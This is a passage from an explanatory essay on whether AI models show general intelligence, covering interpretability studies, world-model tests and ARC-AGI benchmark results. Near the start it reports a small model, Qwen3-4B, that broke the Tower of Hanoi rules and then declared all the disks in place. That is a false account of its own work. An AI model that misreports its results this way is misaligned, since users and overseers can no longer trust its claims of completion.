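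A fairer comparison gives people and models the same conditions and looks at how they fail. Someone solving the Tower of Hanoi with real disks can see where the disks are, so a model should at least be allowed to keep a record of their positions. Someone who does base-nine addition badly at first usually improves after a few corrections and can explain the mistake. People also tend to notice when they are lost. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of freshly generated problems, includes the transcript of a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. At move 23 it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It made another 40 moves and then output that all the disks were in place, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

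That was a small model, and larger ones catch many such errors. But it is more useful to know whether a system notices that its method has failed and finds a better one than whether it ever fails. Most of the tests here can't measure this, because they mark a single attempt at a task whose rules the tester has fully explained. Puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI come closer, because the solver has to work out the rule from a few examples.

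## Finding algorithms inside trained networks

A tester who sees only a model's answers has to guess how it produced them. Researchers who have the model's weights can examine them directly and record its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. No brain scientist has such complete access to a brain, but none of these numbers is labeled with what it represents. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what algorithm they carry out.

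A typical study starts by finding the components that matter for a task. The researchers then state as exactly as they can what those components compute, change them, and check whether the network's answers change as predicted. Suppose they think a group of neurons holds the carry in column addition. If they force those neurons into the "carry" state while the network adds 22 and 35, the answer should change from 57 to 67. Getting 67 would be good evidence that they are right. A general drop in accuracy would be much weaker evidence, because damage to many parts of a network lowers its accuracy, including parts that don't hold the carry.

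### Information a network holds but does not use

To find out what information a network contains, researchers often train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from the network's activations and is sometimes just a weighted sum. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not be using it. Similarly, a radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of a broken wrist, even if the age doesn't affect how the doctor sets the bone.

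A probe can also succeed when there is nothing to find. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers can fit even random values if the network has more internal numbers for each item than there are items. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, either. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on networks trained on the board game Othello. Probes for the state of the board gave different results depending on whether researchers described the pieces as black and white or as belonging to the player to move and the opponent.

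An experiment at Anthropic shows that researchers can decode information from a model's activations during a task that doesn't depend on it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and found that they could read the name of the language from its activations. They then replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence, even though the researchers could decode the language's name during those tasks too.

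### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest case of a complete algorithm inside a trained network. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

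The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The weights turned out to contain a method that nobody had put there. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the main idea as representing numbers by rotations and then combining the rotations. In more detail, the network does the following:

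1. It turns each number into the position of a hand on a dial. On one dial, each unit moves the hand 14/113 of a full turn, so the number a puts the hand at the angle wa, where w = 2π × 14/113. The network represents this position by the two coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. It combines the coordinates of a and b to find where the hand would be after both turns, using the school identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
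3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This amounts to turning the hand back by c and checking how close it is to its starting point. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.
4. It does the same on four other dials with different step sizes, adds up the scores and favours the answer with the highest total.

The sum wraps round at 113 automatically, because 113 units move the hand through exactly 14 full turns. The network needs several dials because some numbers put the hand of a single dial in almost the same position. On the dial above, eight units move the hand 112/113 of a turn, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. On another dial, where each unit moves the hand 35/113 of a turn, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five dials count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4 and the right answer's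 is 5.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account and found that 433 of the network's 512 neurons followed a simple formula based on a single dial. Removing any one of the five dials from the output made the network's errors much worse. When they kept the five dials and removed everything else, the network's error measure fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been adding to the error.

This is strong evidence that training can find a general method from right answers alone, without worked examples. Training doesn't always succeed, since small transformers failed to learn parity in similar conditions. The class of problems is also tiny. The training data included nearly a third of all the sums in that class, and the network can't even represent the number 113.

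Nanda and colleagues tracked the five dials during training and found that the circular method formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low because the memorized answers were still interfering. A tester who used behavioural tests alone after 9,000 passes would have concluded that the network could only memorize, although most of the general method was already in place.

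Training then removed the memorized answers because the researchers penalized large weights, and the circular method needs smaller weights than a table of answers. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never switched to the circular method. This fits the standard Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed on, that an idea has to be both available and selected for.

Other kinds of network can learn the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found rotations and trigonometric identities in a network that generates images of the answers. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions networks without attention that learn the same sums without relying on those identities. A researcher who looked only for the identities would have missed the algorithm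 in those networks.

### How language models add

A small network that does only one kind of arithmetic is much easier to study than a language model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the method that general-purpose language models use for short arithmetic problems. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and make the answers that fit the pattern more likely. Together, these neurons usually produce the correct answer, though none does so alone. Vafa and colleagues cite this work as evidence of a "bag of heuristics".

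In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimates the approximate sum, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The model combines the two to get 95.

An estimate and a last digit are enough to add two-digit numbers reliably. If the estimate is 93 and is off by less than five, 95 is the only possible answer that ends in 5. For ten-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in a billion, so a model that relied on this approach would fail at the long sums a tester would use to check for a general method.

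The dials in Nanda's network are also incomplete clues, since no single dial clearly identifies the answer. But trigonometry guarantees that together they identify the right answer for every pair of numbers. A method can therefore be general even if it looks strange to a person. Nobody has given a similar guarantee for the rules of thumb in language models.

Researchers can't find the algorithm by asking the model. When Lindsey's team asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described the school method of carrying the one. The neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that this account had little to do with how the model got the result. These findings apply to sums that a model does in one go. It may follow the school method when it writes out each column in its chain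 of thought.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude picks a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. In the later Anthropic study, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the line "The soldier marched into the night", and it wrote a second line ending with "the coming fight". "Fight" was already present in the activations at the start of that line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it. Planning is a plausible ingredient of general intelligence, and this is good evidence that a model trained to produce one piece of text at a time can do it. However, the plan covers only one line of a rhyming couplet, and people have written a great many of those.

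### Learning procedures inside the weights

In-context learning raises the possibility that training has produced another learning procedure inside the network. Researchers at Anthropic found a simple component of such a procedure, which they named the induction head.

Suppose a story introduces Tamsin Ockleford, a name that appears nowhere in the training data, and the word "Tamsin" comes up again a page later. One attention component has marked each word with the word that came before it. Another uses these marks to find what followed "Tamsin" the last time, and makes "Ockleford" more likely as the next word. This method is general in that it works for any name, but it only continues something that has already appeared.

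Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might explain most in-context learning. They showed this in small models by intervening on the heads. For large models, their evidence was mainly that the heads formed at about the same point in training as in-context learning suddenly improved. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later removed different attention heads and measured what the models lost. They found that learning a task from a few examples depended mostly on heads that carry a compact representation of the task, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

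Other researchers trained small transformers to learn mathematical functions from examples in their input. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg and colleagues gave a transformer examples of a different random linear function in each prompt, and it learned to predict new values about as well as the standard statistical method. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues worked out weights that make a simplified transformer carry out gradient descent on the examples in its input, and found that training produced something very similar. So a network trained by gradient descent can itself carry out a form of gradient descent while its weights stay fixed.

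How general such a procedure is depends on the training. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of functions a network was trained on. With few functions, the network treated each new one as if it were one from training. With enough functions, it began to learn new ones properly, though these were still linear, like those in training. These experiments show that training can produce a real learning procedure for a family of tasks, but they don't test it on a different kind of task. Nobody knows how wide that family is for a large language model, because nobody has a list of the kinds of task in its training text.

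### Did the network find Newton's laws?

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between each planet and the sun, and his laws also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses didn't cover. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did would also acquire something like Newton's laws. People often call this kind of underlying picture a world model.

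Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. It did this almost perfectly, even for solar systems that weren't in its training data.

The researchers then tested how the network learned something new, because a probe would not have shown which information the network used. Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to fill gaps in its data in a particular way. Someone who understands mechanics will fill them using the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine what happens next. The researchers invented a quantity that depended only on these, trained the network briefly on 100 examples of it, and recorded the network's predictions for other orbits. They did this 100 times with different quantities. If the network relied on Newtonian mechanics, it should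 have made similar predictions each time for orbits in nearly the same physical state.

They often didn't, and orbits in very different states often received similar ones. The researchers also trained the network to predict the force on a planet and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. According to Newton, the force is proportional to

m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found cos(cos(2.19m₁)). For another, it found sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. When the researchers gave a very simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law all five times.

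The network still didn't find the law when Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and gave it two known values from each path. The original comparison can seem unfair because the network had only the paths, and a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its path.

They found something similar in Othello. Their transformer almost always chose a legal move. But when the researchers taught it new facts about positions, it was no more likely than an untrained network to treat two games alike when they had reached the same board. It tended to group boards with the same legal moves, as one would expect if training selected only for predicting the next move. Still, the network had learned something useful about the board. After further training to tell which side had more pieces, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network not first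 trained on Othello games.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, argues that language models never form proper world models. He says that interpretability researchers have had very limited success in finding any, and that the Othello board is the only solid case he has seen. He also objects that nobody can point to an explicit data structure in a language model, like a database entry for each person in a story. But Nanda's network has no such structure either, and it still contains a general method. Vafa and colleagues provide better evidence for Marcus's view, because they test what a network does with whatever it has learned.

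The orbit study's relevance to today's language models is less clear. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a commentary that broadly accepts the results, points out that the network is about 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models. Vafa and colleagues also tested three large models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Because the masses stay the same within a solar system, anyone who guessed that the numbers fell with the square of the distance would only have had to work out one constant. The models mostly did badly, which shows that they failed to recognise a chance to use Newton's law, although they could certainly have recited it. But the test covered only five solar systems,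 and much stronger models have come out since.

Liu and colleagues give a different reason for caution, that the result depended on details of the training. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting representation, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together, and it learned this poorly. Liu's team used the coordinates directly and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use. The table shows how well a probe could recover the force and the shape of the ellipse, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

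| Positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given 100 past positions apparently fitted an ellipse to them, as Kepler did. The network given only two couldn't do this, and represented the force instead, as Newton did. The first network also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only good prediction will therefore tend to favour Kepler's approach over Newton's.

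The failure that Vafa and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed limit of transformers. But Liu's team chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws determine the next position from the last two. People supplied part of the insight here too, though much less than with the grid for multiplication.

Their evidence is also weaker in one respect, because they used only probes. The force bends a planet's path between one step and the next, so a network that predicts the next position from the last two has to compute something close to it. Every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. They suggest that a network of this kind would do better in very unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test that.

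### A shared workspace

The best evidence so far of a general-purpose mechanism in a large language model comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who studied Claude models from late 2025. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they identified the pattern of activations that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word immediately or later. They call these patterns together the J-space and compare it to the global workspace, a proposed mechanism in the brain that makes selected information available to many processes at once.

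When researchers gave a model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appeared in its middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animal worked only in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number, and that the swap doesn't work simply because the "ant" pattern contains a bit of "6".

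The model can also use the same pattern for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. If the model had stored each fact as a separate piece of text, one swap should not have changed all three answers correctly. This counts against the simplest version of the absorbed-work hypothesis. A common format that lets one part of a system use another part's results would be useful in any domain, and nobody designed it, which makes it a plausible candidate for one of the algorithmic ideas.

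Across 16 kinds of question about countries, animals, months and numbers, however, the swap produced the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The method also covers only concepts that the model can express as a single token, so it may miss much of what the model uses. All the swaps involved familiar facts, so they show that a model can flexibly combine things it has learned, but not that it can master a domain where it has to discover the facts.

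The researchers also suppressed the strongest J-space patterns at each point in the text. According to Anthropic, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning. This supports Benson-Tilsen's "missing update", because Claude stayed fluent after losing an ability that looks much closer to general intelligence. The experiment doesn't show that a model could learn to speak fluently without the J-space, since this one had it throughout training.

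Dehaene and colleagues, whose theory of the brain inspired the study, were impressed by the similarities but listed several differences. In the brain, for example, circulating signals maintain the contents of the workspace, which hardly happens in Claude. Claude also has no lasting memory of events. Anthropic was studying its own models and invited the commentary, but as part of that commentary Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights.

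### Nobody knows exactly what to look for

Nanda and colleagues could identify the algorithm in their network because they recognised the trigonometry it used. Vafa and colleagues could test for Newton's laws because physicists had known them for over 300 years. They list the need to specify a world model in advance as a limitation of their method. Nobody has a comparable description of general intelligence, so even if a model's weights contained the complete algorithm today, researchers might study them for years without recognising it.

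Researchers can look for individual algorithmic ideas, such as search. A network that searches should represent options that it goes on to reject, and changing how it evaluates one of them should change its choice. Finding this would be real progress, but AlphaZero also searches and is far from generally intelligent. Without a complete list of the ideas that general intelligence requires, confirming one doesn't show how many are missing.

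One useful experiment wouldn't require a list of the algorithmic ideas needed for general intelligence. Researchers could find the components a model relies on to solve a familiar kind of problem, then check whether it relies on the same ones when it makes progress on an unfamiliar kind. Shared components would favour a general capacity, while separate components for each kind of problem would suggest a collection of specialised methods. Researchers would first need unfamiliar problems on which the model makes some progress.

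## Learning an unfamiliar task from few examples

It is hard to find problems that are unfamiliar to a system trained on a large part of everything people have written. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, set out to make some in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to the usual practice of ranking AI systems by skill at particular tasks, because a developer with enough training data can give a system almost any skill. Skill at chess is good evidence that a person learns well in general, but a chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers.

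### Chollet's formula

Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, given what a system knew beforehand and how much practice it had. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. The full formula also averages over the different courses of practice a system might go through, and gives no credit for those that leave it below a chosen level of skill. The quantities are:

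- *Value* is how much the tester cares about the task. Someone measuring humanlike intelligence would give no value to tasks that mean nothing to people.
- *Skill* is the system's average score on new cases once practice is over.
- *Priors* are the fraction of the solution that the system already contains before practice. Knowing a lot of law costs a system almost nothing here if the task is a card game.
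- *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system gets from practice. If a quick learner has absorbed everything after ten rounds, another ninety don't count against it, but all hundred count for a slow learner that needed them.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction of the solution that neither the system's priors nor the simplest rule that worked in practice will supply.

Chollet illustrates the last of these with points on a line. Suppose a learner's training examples label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The simplest rule that fits them is that only points above zero are "true". If the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule fails, and the learner needed more than the simplest rule that fit its examples.

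Chollet makes "fraction of the solution" exact by treating a solution as a computer program and measuring its information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general procedure can find that length, so nobody can calculate the formula's value for a real AI system. The formula is useful mainly for designing tests and for noticing what a score leaves out.

For example, suppose two people, Ines and Paul, take up a new card game, and after some practice each wins 80% of games against the same opponent. Suppose also that playing this well takes 100 pieces of knowledge of equal size, and that the game is worth 1.

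| | Knew beforehand | Got from practice | Had to work out | Contribution to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0.8 × 60 ÷ 40 = 1.2 |
| Paul | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.8 × 10 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.09 |

Paul had played a very similar game for years. He and Ines are equally skilled, but her score under the formula is about 13 times his. His score is weak evidence of how well he learns, because he had little to work out in this game. To find out, we would have to test him on a game that is new to him.

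Chollet does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet's definition requires more than the ability to master unfamiliar domains. A system that needed ten thousand attempts to master each new domain would have that ability but still do badly on his measure.

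### A puzzle and a game

Chollet's original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

In one well-known puzzle from the public set, the first grid is three squares by three, with some squares in one colour and the rest black, and the second grid is nine by nine. Each coloured square in the first grid becomes a small copy of the whole pattern in the second, and each black square becomes a black block. The solver has to notice that the first grid shows both what to copy and where to put the copies. If the coloured squares run diagonally from the top left to the bottom right, the second grid contains three small copies of that diagonal, placed along its own diagonal. Someone who guesses "make the picture three times bigger" gets the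 size right but fills those three blocks with solid colour.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but combines several rules in one puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, usually called ARC Prize, runs the tests and was co-founded by Chollet. According to its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

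ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a few unlabelled controls. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In the public game ls20, pressing a key moves a small block through a maze. A symbol in the corner of the screen represents something the block carries, and a similar symbol marks a spot in the maze. The carried symbol rotates when the block crosses a certain tile. The level ends if the two symbols match when the block reaches the marked spot. Each move shortens a bar at the edge of the screen, and the player loses one of three lives when the bar is empty.

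By trying things, a player has to find out which part of the screen she controls, connect a tile in one place with a change in another, and guess that the goal is to match the symbols. Later levels combine what she learned in earlier ones. The designers allowed only very basic ideas, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the notion that some things pursue goals, and excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected games that were too alike. Two games were probably too alike if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than separate programs for each.

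The score depends on how many actions a player takes on each level compared with a human baseline. The scoring squares this ratio, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a system that finishes only the first three levels and takes twice the baseline number of actions on each scores 10%.

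When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that an average tester would score 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

### The record

Progress on the grid puzzles was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1 by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

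ARC-AGI-3 took about six months. The results below all come from its "semi-private" set of 55 games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers during a test.

| Model | 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | ARC Prize's minimal harness | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | ARC Prize's minimal harness | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July | ARC Prize's minimal harness | 1.5% |
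| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | ARC Prize's minimal harness | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | ARC Prize's minimal harness | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard (minimal) | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The first figure comes from an April revision. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model, but it is the original Astra's scores that need explaining.

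### What the harness contributed

The last two rows of the table describe the same model. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

In July, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol could finish commercial video games but did so badly on small puzzles. Its staff found that ARC Prize's harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of deleting it, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth.

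Other harnesses contain strategy from the people who built them. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. A good part of the strategy behind the 97.1% score came from the harness's builders. In response to OpenAI's result, Chollet ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepted general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

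The Provider Adapter lets the model remember its recent reasoning, as every human tester could, but gives it no strategy for the games. For comparing a system with people, that seems fairer than the Standard harness, under which the model loses its recent reasoning and has to rely on notes. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models with each other and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it.

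The memory settings were clearly necessary for the last 37 points of Astra's 99.9%, but they were not sufficient, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings, and on easier games. Most of the gap between Sol and Astra must come from the models. But many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effect of the models with the effect of the settings, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) argues more generally that changing what an agent sees or is allowed to do creates a different environment, even when the underlying task is the same. By that standard, the fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, both without the memory settings.

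### Had the models practised?

In terms of Chollet's formula, Astra had close to perfect skill and little experience of each game, but nobody outside OpenAI knows its priors. If its training included thousands of similar games, it was in Paul's position and had less to work out than the people who took the test.

Models have certainly been trained on the older grid puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses that colour code, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. This doesn't establish that the model had seen the test puzzles, which were private. The foundation suspects a less direct route, in which a developer has a model generate and solve new puzzles of the same type, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds,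 the training data may contain many puzzles similar to a private one.

A competition result makes this more plausible. An NVIDIA team won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion weights, tiny by current standards. They trained it on artificially generated puzzles and trained it further during the test. It scored 24%, eight times o3's score, and ARC Prize reported a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The small model did better because it had been trained for this sort of puzzle, not because it was closer to general intelligence than o3.

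To prevent this, ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games, and its private games are harder and deliberately different. But the format has been public since 2025, so companies can build their own games in the same style. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private collection of puzzle games called Witness, used it to test whether this had happened with Claude Opus 5. On Witness, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5, and it had improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have learned them elsewhere. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor.

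Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game might be an isolated slip. He noted that the older model also beats Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it is far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains, but much smaller ones than on ARC-AGI-3. The size of Opus 5's jump is therefore most likely due to both practice with similar games and better reasoning. Finding out whether the same is true of Astra's scores would require a similar test on games from outside the ARC series.

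### The price of a move

Chollet's formula leaves out computation, though he lists it among other kinds of efficiency that a tester could add. ARC-AGI-3 also counts only actions that change the game, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, and its best run with the Standard harness cost about $475 per game. Human testers cost ARC Prize about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

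A system that learns a game's rules on a budget of a few hundred dollars must use something better than exhaustive search. In theory, a program with enough computation could learn the rules in few moves by listing every set of rules that fits what it has seen, choosing the move that would eliminate most of them, and repeating. But if the rules take 200 bits to write down, there are about 10⁶⁰ candidates, far too many to list on that budget. Astra's costs also suggest that its score didn't come from sheer computation. With the Standard harness, its run at the highest reasoning setting cost about half as much as its run with no reasoning, presumably because it wasted fewer moves.

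With the Provider Adapter and the reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7%. This result is harder to interpret because it fits two explanations equally well. The games may not be very hard for a strong model that can remember what has happened, or training may have already stored so much about such games in the weights that the model had little left to work out.

### Why the result still counts as learning

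Success on a new puzzle is still meaningful when the solver has prepared for that type of puzzle. The human testers were prepared too, since the testing took place in San Francisco, where most adults have probably played video games and expect levels, lives and something to unlock. The testers still had to discover the rules of each game, and so did Astra. Nobody could have given it the answers, because the private games have different mechanics from the public ones and come without instructions. If a model has practised on thousands of games and can then learn a new one as quickly as a person, it has acquired a general method for learning games.

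Trial and error can't explain the score either. In a small preview competition in 2025, the winning entry reached 12.58% by learning which actions changed the screen and relying on chance to find a solution. But the designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, and the scoring heavily penalises wasted moves. A system can average 99.9% only by finishing almost every level of every game at close to human efficiency. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The people had less reason to save moves, because ARC Prize paid them a bonus for finishing a game but nothing for finishing it in few moves. Even so, a model working out the rules by trial and error would have needed many more moves than they did.

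Astra's notes give some idea of how it managed this. It recorded the objects, their positions, the rules it had inferred and the steps it planned in a compact algebraic shorthand that it invented as it went along. With the Standard harness, these notes are most of the information the model has when choosing its next move, so they affect its play and are not just an explanation written afterwards. In a separate test, ARC Prize let the model write and run code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it worked roughly as a good scientist or engineer would with an unfamiliar machine. It first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for fights and another to predict the patrols, and it wrote a further program to compare its predictions with what happened.

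The strongest reason to take the scores seriously is that skeptics of language models chose the test before the results came in. Demski had complained that people redefine creativity as whatever AI has not yet done, but Chollet and his colleagues committed themselves in advance. In their launch paper, they wrote that even the latest models had limited ability to cover new domains, and that this was a key reason the models fell short of general intelligence. They also expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. Around the launch, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Within six months, ARC Prize acknowledged that the expectation about actions had been wrong. In a statement for OpenAI's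 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Kamradt called the model a meaningful step change, partly because of how efficiently it learns to solve new environments.

The same commitments also limit what the result can prove. ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it repeated in September that it does not claim Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike most of the world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry about Chollet's whole approach, that a test built on one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. ARC Prize also designs each new version around tasks that are hard for current AI, so the low scores at launch were not good evidence that AI systems lacked the necessary ideas. OpenAI's two settings suggest that part of the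 early failure was due only to forgetting.

These scores count heavily against the simple form of the absorbed-work hypothesis. A system that fails wherever human examples give no guidance should not be able to learn dozens of new games in about half as many moves as people need. To keep the hypothesis, a defender would have to suppose that the training data covered the space of possible games very densely. Someone could check this by testing Astra in a format that no developer has had time to prepare for.

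They help much less in deciding between the other two hypotheses. We would expect success on ARC-AGI-3 if all the ideas needed for general intelligence are present, but a system could also succeed without some of them. Most attempts by people lasted under ten minutes, so a system could get a perfect score while lacking what it needs to learn a subject over several months or to choose its own problems. Someone who gives a score like Astra's a 90% chance if all the ideas are present, and a 60% chance if one or two are missing, would get a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

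## Learning from limited data and retaining what is learned

GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than people to learn an ARC-AGI-3 game. But leading models learn so quickly only after training on more text than anyone could read, while people need little data for both their earlier learning and the new game. People also remember what they learned a month later, which a model with fixed weights can't do unless the information is stored outside those weights.

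### What the amount of data reveals

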